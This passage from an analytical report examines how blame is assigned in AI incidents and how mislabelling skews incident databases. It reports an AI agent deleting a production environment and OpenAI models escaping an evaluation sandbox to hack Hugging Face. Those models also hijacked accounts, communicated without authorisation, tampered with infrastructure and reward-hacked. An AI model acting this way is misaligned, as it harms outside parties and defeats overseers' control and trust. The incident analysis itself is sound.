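In its reply, Amazon reasons that someone set the permissions wrongly, so the model did not fail. The same inference comes up in many of these disputes. A simplified version of the outage shows why the conclusion doesn't follow.

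| | The agent tries to delete the environment | The agent looks for a safer fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions too broad** | Outage | No outage |
| **Permissions correct** | Two people review the change and stop it | No outage |

The outage required both overly broad permissions and an agent that tried to delete the environment. Correct permissions or a more careful agent would have prevented it, so both conditions are but-for causes. Proving that one was present doesn't rule out the other. For example, the agent's choice to delete the environment doesn't show that the engineers did nothing wrong.

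Suppose a company gives an agent 100,000 jobs, the permissions are too broad in 5 percent of them, and the agent tries to delete something it should keep in two of every 1,000. If the two problems are unrelated, the company can expect ten outages. Fixing either the permissions or the agent would prevent all ten, so it makes no sense to divide them between "human error" and "AI error" in shares that add up to 100 percent.

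The same numbers can be used to test Amazon's defence that any tool could have caused the outage. If experienced engineers would wrongly delete something in one of every 20,000 jobs, with the same faulty permissions they would cause one outage in 400,000 jobs, while the agent would cause 40. If engineers made the mistake as often as the agent, Amazon would be largely right, because replacing people with AI would not have changed the risk. Nobody outside Amazon can do this calculation with real figures. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the company wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly.

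The inference about permissions would be correct if an engineer had told Kiro to delete the environment, or had told it that nothing in there mattered, because the agent would then only have done as it was told. The agent's instructions and logs would show whether this happened. Without them, the outage gets the code "people", and also "learned model" if the Financial Times's sources described the agent's decision accurately.

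### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an unusually automated cyberattack on its systems. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. While OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software, they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to help with hacking for the test.

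News coverage quickly settled on the word "rogue". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word to OpenAI, but the quoted words of its chief executive, Sam Altman, were much less dramatic: "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

Security specialists objected within days. Сизов (2026) gives their argument in *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI had described the test environment as highly isolated, but it still had a limited connection to the outside through another company's software, and the models found an unknown flaw in that software. The specialists thought it was a mistake to rely on the software at all, because they expect software to have flaws. Dan Guido, founder of the security company Trail of Bits, called the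 incident a containment failure with the safeguards switched off.

By September, some commentators had gone further. In *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure*, Bolt (2026) presented the incident as human error rather than a rogue attack. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the supposedly rogue agents "actually do what they are programmed to do".

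That last claim is hard to defend if "programmed" has its usual meaning. People had asked the models to break into software and had deliberately made them more willing to do it, so the hacking itself was prompted. But nobody had asked them to leave the test or attack Hugging Face. A model trained to succeed at hard tasks may find a forbidden way to do so. Its developers are responsible for that possibility, even though they did not instruct the model to act that way. Under the codes used here, such behaviour is "learned model".

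According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the cause was "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning strategies their developers did not want. It also named an internal research model, which the public could not use, as the main source of the activity.

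OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses a message board that emerged during the tests, unauthorised communication, tampering with infrastructure, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting the way a task is marked instead of doing the task. But it also covers two choices by OpenAI, which gave the models tasks with no "safe exit" and limited the reach of safeguards in internal tests.

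*The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer that relays figures from the AI evaluation group METR, gives some evidence of how consistently the agents behaved. It covers 1,206 agents that were involved in some way. Roughly 700 of their transcripts contained evidence that the agent took part in the attack. In at least 20 transcripts, an agent asked itself whether it should join the attack or other cheating or hacking. METR found no sign that any agent had tried to warn a person.

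About 500 of the agents did not join in. This suggests that the agents' own choices mattered, since nearly all of them should have joined in if the open connection alone had determined what they did. However, some of the 500 may have had different tasks or run out of time. The explainer's front page is also less precise than its data. It states that 1,200 agents "broke out", while the text beside it describes them only as involved "somehow".

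The evidence against OpenAI's staff and managers has also grown. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged, in a technical report published on 26 August, that it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May.

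Marcus reproduces a summary of a New York Times investigation that traces the human part of the cause to an even earlier point. According to the summary, two employees had emailed executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

The attack on Hugging Face required models that would go after an outside company, a way out of the test environment, and managers who kept the tests running after earlier escapes. It should therefore be coded as both "learned model" and "people". Treating it as a human failure is reasonable when planning the next test, because a laboratory can seal an environment more reliably than it can change a model's behaviour. But if "human failure" were the only cause recorded, the evidence about AI failures would lose one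 of the clearest known cases of models doing serious harm that nobody had requested.

The recorded cause would also have depended on when the case was coded. On 17 July, a careful editor would have chosen "cannot tell". A week later, the choice would have depended on whether the editor had read the "rogue" headlines or the security specialists. After August, an editor could have supported both causes from OpenAI's own publications. If AIM, the OECD's monitor, dated the event to Hugging Face's disclosure, its four-day period for gathering articles ended the day before OpenAI identified its models as the attackers.

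### A chatbot, an analyst and a Chinese ship

In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the mistake on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war". The US military has published nothing comparable to the technical report that OpenAI eventually released.

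The fullest retelling, by Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, allows the steps to be separated:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
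4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

The false report would not have existed without the chatbot's wrong answer, and the analyst would probably have stopped it by checking properly. The codes are again "learned model" and "people". AI's part in the third step is easy to miss because the software seems to have done exactly what the analyst wanted. It produced a properly formatted report, and the familiar format apparently made a weak conclusion look like ordinary intelligence work. A database that records only AI malfunctions would leave out that contribution.

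How the chatbot went wrong is less certain. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the answer a hallucination. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) more cautiously points out that CNN's report doesn't establish exactly how the analyst used AI. The chatbot may have invented the cargo, misread an ambiguous manifest, or received a leading question. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

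News accounts of the incident differ on who made the error and who discovered it. In The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the text from the news agency AFP attributes the misidentification to the chatbot, but the summary line on the same page attributes it to the analyst. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst from Special Operations Command with discovering the problem, while other accounts credit officials. Software given only one of these pages could easily assign a different cause from software given another.

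Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She added that AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see the sources. On this view, AI makes an existing human weakness more likely to cause harm.

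Research on how people use language models supports Schneider. Defense One (2026) describes work from Wharton in which users spent less and less time checking a model's results and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". If this happens at work, the two conditions in the permissions example are no longer unrelated. Suppose analysts normally catch nine out of ten wrong conclusions, but only five out of ten after months with a fluent chatbot. Five times as many errors then get through, even if the chatbot is no less accurate than the sources it replaced. An investigator would find that an analyst had failed to check and might record "human error", although the chatbot had made that failure more likely.

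### Disputes in which AI may get too much of the blame

The opposite error occurred in the same war. After an American missile strike killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, critics were quick to suspect AI, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were responsible. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command system.

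On this evidence the main code is "people", because old data in a military database is not a learned model's mistake. The software may still have contributed. Maven helped the military strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, which left little time to notice an old record, and Palantir later changed the system to re-review its intelligence before recommending targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* names AI in its headline, but it also quotes the retired general Jack Shanahan as seeing no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The code for whether a model's output was a necessary condition remains "cannot tell".

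A theft raises a different question when the AI system involved belongs to the victim. Suppose thieves spend months preparing to rob a company, and one of their steps is to hijack one of the company's AI tools. None of the other steps requires AI.

That is a good reason not to call the whole theft an AI attack, but it doesn't settle whether the thieves needed the tool. They might have found another way in, perhaps through an employee's account, and caused much the same loss without AI. If only the tool could have given them access, it passes the but-for test even though every other step was conventional.

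The word "hijacking" can also describe incidents with two different causes. A thief who logs in with a stolen password and uses a tool's normal functions is misusing a working system, much like the police officers who tracked people with licence-plate readers. A thief who gets a model to ignore its instructions has exploited something the model learned. Both cases are coded "people", but adding the code "learned model" would require evidence that the tool's model accepted instructions it should have refused.

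### Moral crumple zones and the choice of label

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes one recurring pattern in these disputes. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the front of a modern car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

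One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the aircraft's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Much of the public discussion was about their mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice for that situation. The Uber crash in Tempe is a similar case. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

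Calling the Kiro outage "user error" directs attention to whoever set up the access, but Amazon had built the agent and was pressing its employees to use it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, managers had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. The analyst in the Chinese ship case also worked under a policy of rapid adoption. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 aimed to give three million personnel direct access to AI models, while the military had no single standard for checking their output.

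The operators still bear some of the blame, since the analyst passed on an extraordinary claim without verifying it and somebody at Amazon misconfigured the access. Elish's idea is most useful as a reminder to look for the people and systems behind the nearest operator. It doesn't cover every accusation of human error. When security specialists and the New York Times's sources blamed OpenAI, they meant the company and its executives, who had far more control over the tests than a pilot has over an autopilot's design.

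A model can also be blamed for decisions that people made. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), an opinion column, complains that the AI industry tends to blame its models for operating within limits that staff have set. A headline about a rogue agent makes it easier to overlook the executives who kept the tests running.

Most of the parties have a reason to prefer one label. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, so blaming "user error" protects its product. Amazon is evidently willing to blame software, at least when the software is not an AI product under scrutiny. When a much larger AWS outage disrupted services such as Alexa and Snapchat for 15 hours in October 2025, the company blamed a bug in its automation software.

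OpenAI has mixed incentives. A story about highly capable models can serve as advertising, and the company argued in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that such models could help defenders find weaknesses first. But admitting that its models were misaligned, and that staff had seen earlier escapes, exposes OpenAI to lawsuits and regulation. Because of that risk, those admissions deserve more weight than Amazon's denial. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that AI safety "will be solved in the open". His view appears sincere, but it also suits a company that hosts open models.

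Customers often have the opposite interest from the developer. A business that has lost data would rather blame the agent than its own access settings, especially if it hopes for compensation. Critics have less money at stake, but a label can support an argument they were already making. Someone who thinks language models are overrated may say the agent "did what it was programmed to do", while someone who fears a loss of control may call it "rogue". Both descriptions leave out something without which the harm would not have happened.

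### How blaming the operator hides a model's failure

A publicly known incident can still become a missed case. An editor at the AI Incident Database who took Amazon's statement literally could reasonably reject the Kiro outage under the guide's exclusions for routine outages and ordinary access-control failures. If the outage were included, MIT's software might still label the main cause "human", because its definition depends on who the articles present as responsible.

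The Amazon and Chinese ship disputes became public only because insiders talked. The Financial Times relied on four sources to connect Kiro with an outage that had ended two months earlier. CNN also relied on four sources, several months after the ship continued on its way, and they said that comparable errors had happened before. Without these insiders, AWS customers would have known only that a billing tool broke, and the military might have put the bad report down to another careless analyst.

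To find cases like these, an auditor would have to start with outage reports, disciplinary files and corrected intelligence reports that organisations had already attributed to human error, and ask whether anyone involved had been using a model. Searching AI incident collections more carefully won't uncover them. Most of the records an auditor would need are private, and many were probably written by people who never thought to ask about model use.

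## Press coverage and experiments on blame

When an incident becomes public, someone usually names a cause long before anyone has examined the system. The claim may come from an official, a company with a product to sell, or a reporter on deadline. Database editors and sorting software rely on the resulting articles, so a mistaken label in the press can end up in a database even if everyone working on it follows the rules.

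### The grounding of American flights

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, network problems affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct American air traffic between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. About an hour into the halt, Raw Story's *Shock as national plane grounding comes after union left out* (2026) presented the FAA's explanation, a communications problem, alongside reports that the agency had started using a new AI tool. This wording encourages readers to connect the tool with the halt, without stating that one caused the other.

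People had some reason to suspect AI. Three days earlier, the FAA had published a fact sheet promoting the national rollout of SMART, an AI system that advises air traffic controllers, according to *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop* (Greenwood, 2026). Greenwood argues that technology companies and the government had spent years describing AI as immensely powerful, so they could hardly complain when people suspected it of breaking things.

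Officials answered the same evening. According to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy explained that SMART only makes recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar data for controllers. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference. But Greenwood reports that by the following Tuesday, Mullin was on Fox News endorsing the theory that AI was responsible.

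The technical explanation took longer and is still in dispute:

- CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who blamed a network update that led to a reboot, a crash and the outage.
- The FAA reported roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed ageing equipment. It identified the routers where the flood began as Juniper devices.
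- The router's maker replied that the device had worked as its installer configured it.
- On 30 November, the network contractor L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper wire to fibre.

*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) describes most of these accounts and notes that the FAA's public page still listed the root cause as under investigation. Duffy later told senators that a router error and inadequate network monitoring had contributed, according to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

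Duffy had a reason to protect a system his department was promoting, so his denial alone would be weak evidence. The later accounts are more persuasive because L3Harris and the router's maker each had a strong interest in blaming something else, and neither blamed SMART. The likely codes are "rules", if the routers' built-in procedures clashed, and "people", if someone configured them badly. Nothing supports "learned model", so the ground stop doesn't belong in a collection of AI incidents.

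Greenwood suggests a less direct connection, in which organisations make mistakes because they rush security updates for fear of hackers who use AI. Even if that happened here, the cause would be fear of AI rather than an AI system, so the incident would still be coded as "people".

An automated monitor could easily have missed the correction. AIM gathers articles for four days, so its collection on the ground stop would have ended around the day of Mullin's television appearance, almost two weeks before L3Harris described the router problem. The same delay affected a much more serious case earlier in the year.

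### The school in Minab

An American missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The military was using Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven system, and much of the early coverage focused on AI. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI models, data-crunching programs or other technical means were to blame. It also said that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

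By then there was already a better explanation. Officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Futurism's account of the newspaper's findings. Officials told the newspaper that bombing the school was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation found. Just Security likewise says the preliminary inquiry's core finding was a targeting error caused by the agency's outdated coding of the site. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role, contrary to widespread early reports.

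Later reporting showed how the old data had survived. According to a Los Angeles Times account cited by The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. Albergotti adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, which a reviewer would have noticed only by comparing them with older pictures. The missing link was an ordinary fault of design and management that could have caused the same strike in a military without language models.

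The two main databases handled the case very differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* has a cautious title, which describes a "purportedly AI-enabled" system as "reportedly implicated". Its description mentions the competing explanation, possible reliance on outdated target data, but the title names only the AI system.

The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) blames the targeting error on a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", in a machine-written summary. The entry is dated 18 March, a week after the New York Times article. The software had part of the correct explanation, since the summary mentions outdated data and maps, but the summary includes them only as a detail in a story about AI. Part of the explanation for the label concerns Anthropic's refusal to permit unrestricted military use of its models. The software seems to have merged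 the strike with this contract dispute, which was in the news at the same time.

An editor who reads the later reports can revise Incident 1492, but someone who has counted the OECD entry as an AI targeting failure would have to notice the mismatch without help.

### The 80 percent figure for ransomware

A wrong label can also cover thousands of events at once. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed in the subtitle of *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that 80 percent of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

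The trade press repeated the number. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, published in September, Sivesind (2025) reported that AI had "powered" 80.83 percent of about 2,800 attacks, or more than 2,272 of them. Sivesind assured readers that the statistic was not theoretical and described criminals deploying AI agents that ran whole campaigns by themselves.

Security specialists criticized the paper at the end of October. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that the paper cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as evidence, but that none of them mentioned AI. Techzine reports that critics found references to malware projects that had been inactive for years and could not tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont thought the paper resembled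 marketing. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October, more than six months after the date on the paper, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* describes the withdrawal as forced.

Another problem with the paper's wording was that it attributed the attacks to criminals who used AI, which is a much weaker claim than saying that AI drove each attack. Suppose a gang carries out 100 attacks and uses a chatbot to polish the ransom note in five of them. Counting every attack by a gang that uses AI gives 100, while counting only the attacks in which AI was used gives five. Quite possibly, none of the attacks would have failed without the chatbot.

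The figure's two decimal places made it look carefully measured. The count of attacks was exact, but the classification of which ones involved AI was doubtful. Withdrawing the paper couldn't undo its effect the way editing a database entry can, because other people had already copied the percentage into their own articles.

### What studies of AI news have measured

The ground stop, Minab and the ransomware paper are well known partly because someone corrected the original claims, so these cases can't show how often journalists get a cause wrong. A researcher could estimate that by taking a random sample of stories about AI failures and recording whether each one names the type of system, what evidence it gives that AI was involved, and whether later findings agreed with it. The available content analyses mostly measure themes, tone and sources instead.

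The work closest to this subject is a Swiss project on AI errors. *From ChatGPT to crime* (Barassi, Scharenberg et al., 2023) summarises the project's analysis of more than 500 British, French and German articles published between February 2020 and February 2022. The researchers studied how journalists framed errors in facial, speech and emotion recognition, and in fields such as policing, work and health. Only a few of the health articles addressed an actual malfunction of the technology. Most attributed errors to the absence of a "human factor" or of human intelligence.

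An explanation like that would help a database coder very little. If a symptom checker gives bad advice, "it lacks human judgement" is equally true of a decision tree that a doctor wrote and a neural network trained on patient records. Barassi and colleagues also found that journalists, especially in Britain, often traced errors to wider social causes such as systemic racism. Such explanations can be right and important, but a coder can't learn from them how the bias got into a particular program.

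Other studies show that the tone of coverage has changed. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* found that nearly 60 percent of British news articles on AI in 2018 were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, and industry sources were almost twice as common as academic ones. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a later study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which found more critical coverage than earlier accounts had suggested. By October 2026, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) described North American news about AI as stressing caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration.

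Both enthusiastic and critical coverage can lead to incidents being wrongly classified as AI failures. A journalist who relies on a company's press release may repeat its description of a simple program as AI, and one who expects AI to cause trouble may suspect it too quickly when something breaks. But a cautious article can be accurate, and none of these findings on tone shows that more critical coverage is more often wrong about causes.

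The databases provide better evidence of missing technical detail. In the trial by Pittaras and McGregor, coders were nearly certain of only about half their labels. Company statements rarely supply the missing detail. Richards and colleagues report that since the AI Incident Database began recording responses from developers and deployers, only 5.8 percent of new incidents had received one.

### What changes when a system is called "AI"

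The name of a system affects what people believe about it, even when the technical facts are the same. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two experiments with English-speaking adults, mostly from Britain.

In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "computer program", "algorithm", "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". They rated whatever the term brought to mind, without being told how it worked or what it was for. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the term accounted for.

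| Property | Variation explained by the term | How "artificial intelligence" compared |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% | Less familiar than "computer program" or "algorithm", more familiar than "robot" |
| Tangibility, or how easily people can picture it | 36% | Less tangible than "computer" or "robot", more so than "algorithm" |
| Competence | 18% | More competent than "algorithm", "automated system" or "machine learning" |
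| Controllability | 14% | Less controllable than "computer", "computer program" or "robot" |
| Human-like qualities, such as intentions | 14% | More human-like than most of the other terms |
| Complexity | 11% | More complex than "computer", "automated system" or "decision support system" |

The ratings for control and intentions matter most for deciding what caused a failure. If a newspaper calls Robodebt's averaging formula "AI", readers may imagine that it had purposes of its own and that officials struggled to control it, although the officials could have stopped it at any time.

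The choice of term made no significant difference, however, when the same participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the explicit comparison with humans may have led people to treat every term as "not a human".

The second experiment had 622 participants and used realistic situations. Each person read that "an algorithm", "artificial intelligence", one of four other kinds of system or a human manager had made a decision about an employee called Chris. The decision either assigned Chris to check a machine or evaluated his phone calls with customers. Participants rated fairness and trust on seven-point scales.

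Overall, people rated the decision as fairer when the system making it was called "an algorithm" or "a sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and "a robot", more than "artificial intelligence". Ratings of procedural justice, based on seven questions about topics such as bias, did not differ by term. The results depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any term for evaluating calls and the worst for assigning maintenance work.

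Langer and colleagues were partly repeating an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, which had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm that assigned work. They got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or "robot". But when they called it "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm", an "automated system" or a "sophisticated statistical model", people trusted it significantly less than the manager. A research team could therefore have confirmed or contradicted Lee's finding by choosing a different term.

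The finer comparisons are tentative because each combination of term and task had only about 44 participants. More importantly, neither experiment described a harm, so they don't show that people would blame "AI" more than "a computer program" for the same accident.

### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that how much people blame a machine depends on whether a human also made a mistake. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants put more blame on whichever had erred, but when both did, they blamed the machine less.

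The second situation resembles the Uber crash in Tempe and many incidents with coding agents. If readers, prosecutors or editors think like the participants, some failures of learned models in which a person was also at fault will be recorded as human error. The researchers warned that, for this reason, the public might react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

People may nevertheless draw broader conclusions from a machine's failure than from a person's. Longoni, Cian and Kyung reported 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). Participants who read about an algorithm's failure in a public service were more inclined to expect other algorithms to fail than participants who read about a person's failure were to expect other people to fail. This is compatible with the results on shared blame, because people can assign a machine little blame in one case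 and still distrust machines in general. A mislabelled incident could therefore also make readers more suspicious of systems that work quite differently.

Participants in experiments like these are neither reporters nor trained coders. A reporter chooses words under pressure from editors, sources and deadlines, which an online questionnaire doesn't reproduce. A coder works from written definitions and, in the better projects, has a colleague who checks the answers. Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, came somewhat closer to these roles by studying how an outside party, such as an auditor, assigns responsibility for an automation failure. Their participants were university students, so the result may not carry over to professionals.

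The effect on coders would be easy to test. A database's staff could give two groups of coders the same incident reports, replace "AI" with "software" in one group's copies, and compare the causes each group chooses. The staff could run the same test on the language models that now do most of the coding. There is reason to expect an effect on them, since operators' wording seems to have misled the language model that Jang used to read robotaxi crash reports.

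### Ordinary software sold as AI, and AI kept quiet

Calling a system "artificial intelligence" can help a company sell it because, as Langer and colleagues point out, the term can make the system sound complex and new. In 2019, the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies and found evidence that AI was material to the business in only about 60 percent of cases. Outside analysts had often done the classifying, so the remaining companies had not necessarily lied.

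Some companies did mislead people. In March 2024, two American investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were doing much of the work by hand.

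If Nate had ordered the wrong shoes for a customer before the charges became public, a reporter could reasonably have described an AI error, although the right code would have been "people". Neither an editor reading the company's website nor a customer using the app could have discovered this. The editors' guide warns that a company's use of the word "AI" is not enough evidence, but early on there may be no other evidence.

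After an incident, the incentive often reverses. A company that had advertised its AI may prefer to talk about user error, as Amazon did over Kiro, or about its chatbot's age, as Air Canada did. Other companies may never have told customers that AI was involved. The technology site CNET published software-written financial advice under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to open a note to learn about the automation. To readers who didn't know, a false statement in one of these articles looked like a journalist's mistake.

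CNET eventually corrected more than half of its AI-written stories, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), and its owner temporarily paused the practice. CNET also told readers that a human editor had checked the facts before publication. If so, the case should be labeled both "learned model" and "people", because the software wrote the errors and the editors let them through.

Measuring how often companies keep quiet is much harder. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies describe in filings to the American financial regulator. It classes an incident as "missed" if the company involved did not disclose that type of risk. A missed incident doesn't prove concealment, because the study can't establish whether the incident cost the company anything. The sample also leaves out private companies, although OpenAI alone is linked to more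 incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

The larger problem is that all 1,901 incidents were already in a database. If a bank blamed a clerk for a letter its language model wrote, that incident would not be among them, however carefully someone read the bank's filings.

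## How label errors change counts, shares and trends

Some of the labels behind a yearly chart of AI failures are wrong, and how much the errors matter depends on whether the reader wants a count, a share or a trend. A database can miss most failures and still show correctly that they doubled. It can also get one year's total almost right and then show a rise that never happened. Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades, because medical tests also miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones.

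### The label as an imperfect test

Take every event that could have entered a database as a failure of a learned model, whether or not it did. Let p be the true share of these events that were such failures, and q the share that carry the label. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that get the label, and specificity (Sp) is the share of other events that rightly don't. The label then goes to two groups, the failures it catches and the other events it catches by mistake:

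q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Suppose there are 1,000 events, 30 percent of them real failures, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80.

| | Labelled | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of learned models | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Other events | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The count is 410 when it should be 300, and 140 of the 410 are false inclusions. There are this many because a specificity of 80 percent means that the label is wrongly given to 20 percent of the 700 events that were not failures. False inclusions make up a much larger share of the count when the kind of failure is rare. If only 30 of the 1,000 events were real failures, the same label would go to 27 of them and to 194 other events, so 88 percent of the labelled events would be false inclusions.

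Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards. Multiplying out the equation gives q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30, which is the true share. Rogan and Gladen published this correction, which is named after them, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

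*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains when the estimator fails. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. This happens, for example, when a label is applied to 40 percent of real failures and 40 percent of everything else. Such a label carries no information about which incidents are real failures, so the true share can't be recovered from it. When the sum is close to 1, the formula gives an estimate, but small errors in the inputs can change it a lot.

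The formula can also give impossible answers. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) applies the same kind of correction to a trial of Viagra. A questionnaire classed 85 of 112 men as improved, or 76 percent, but an earlier study had estimated its sensitivity at 74 percent. The corrected number of improved men was 116.5 out of 112. An analyst who gets a result like this can at least see that the borrowed error rates don't fit the data.

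A plausible estimate can be just as wrong, and the error is harder to notice. With the same 410 labels, guessing a specificity of 0.85 gives an estimated true share of 35 percent, while guessing 0.70 gives 18 percent. None of the groups that recoded entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) measured the sensitivity or specificity of its coding, so for now the correction is mainly useful for trying out assumptions.

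Measured error rates may not help much if they come from small studies. Edwards and colleagues corrected a survey in which 5.3 percent of pregnant women had tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4 percent, with an even larger standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 women without HIV. An auditor of AI incidents would likewise need many confirmed non-failures, which few people have any reason to collect.

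### Why checking the entries finds only the false inclusions

An auditor who investigated all 410 labelled events would find that 270, or 66 percent, were real failures. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula, which is Se × p / q in the notation used here.

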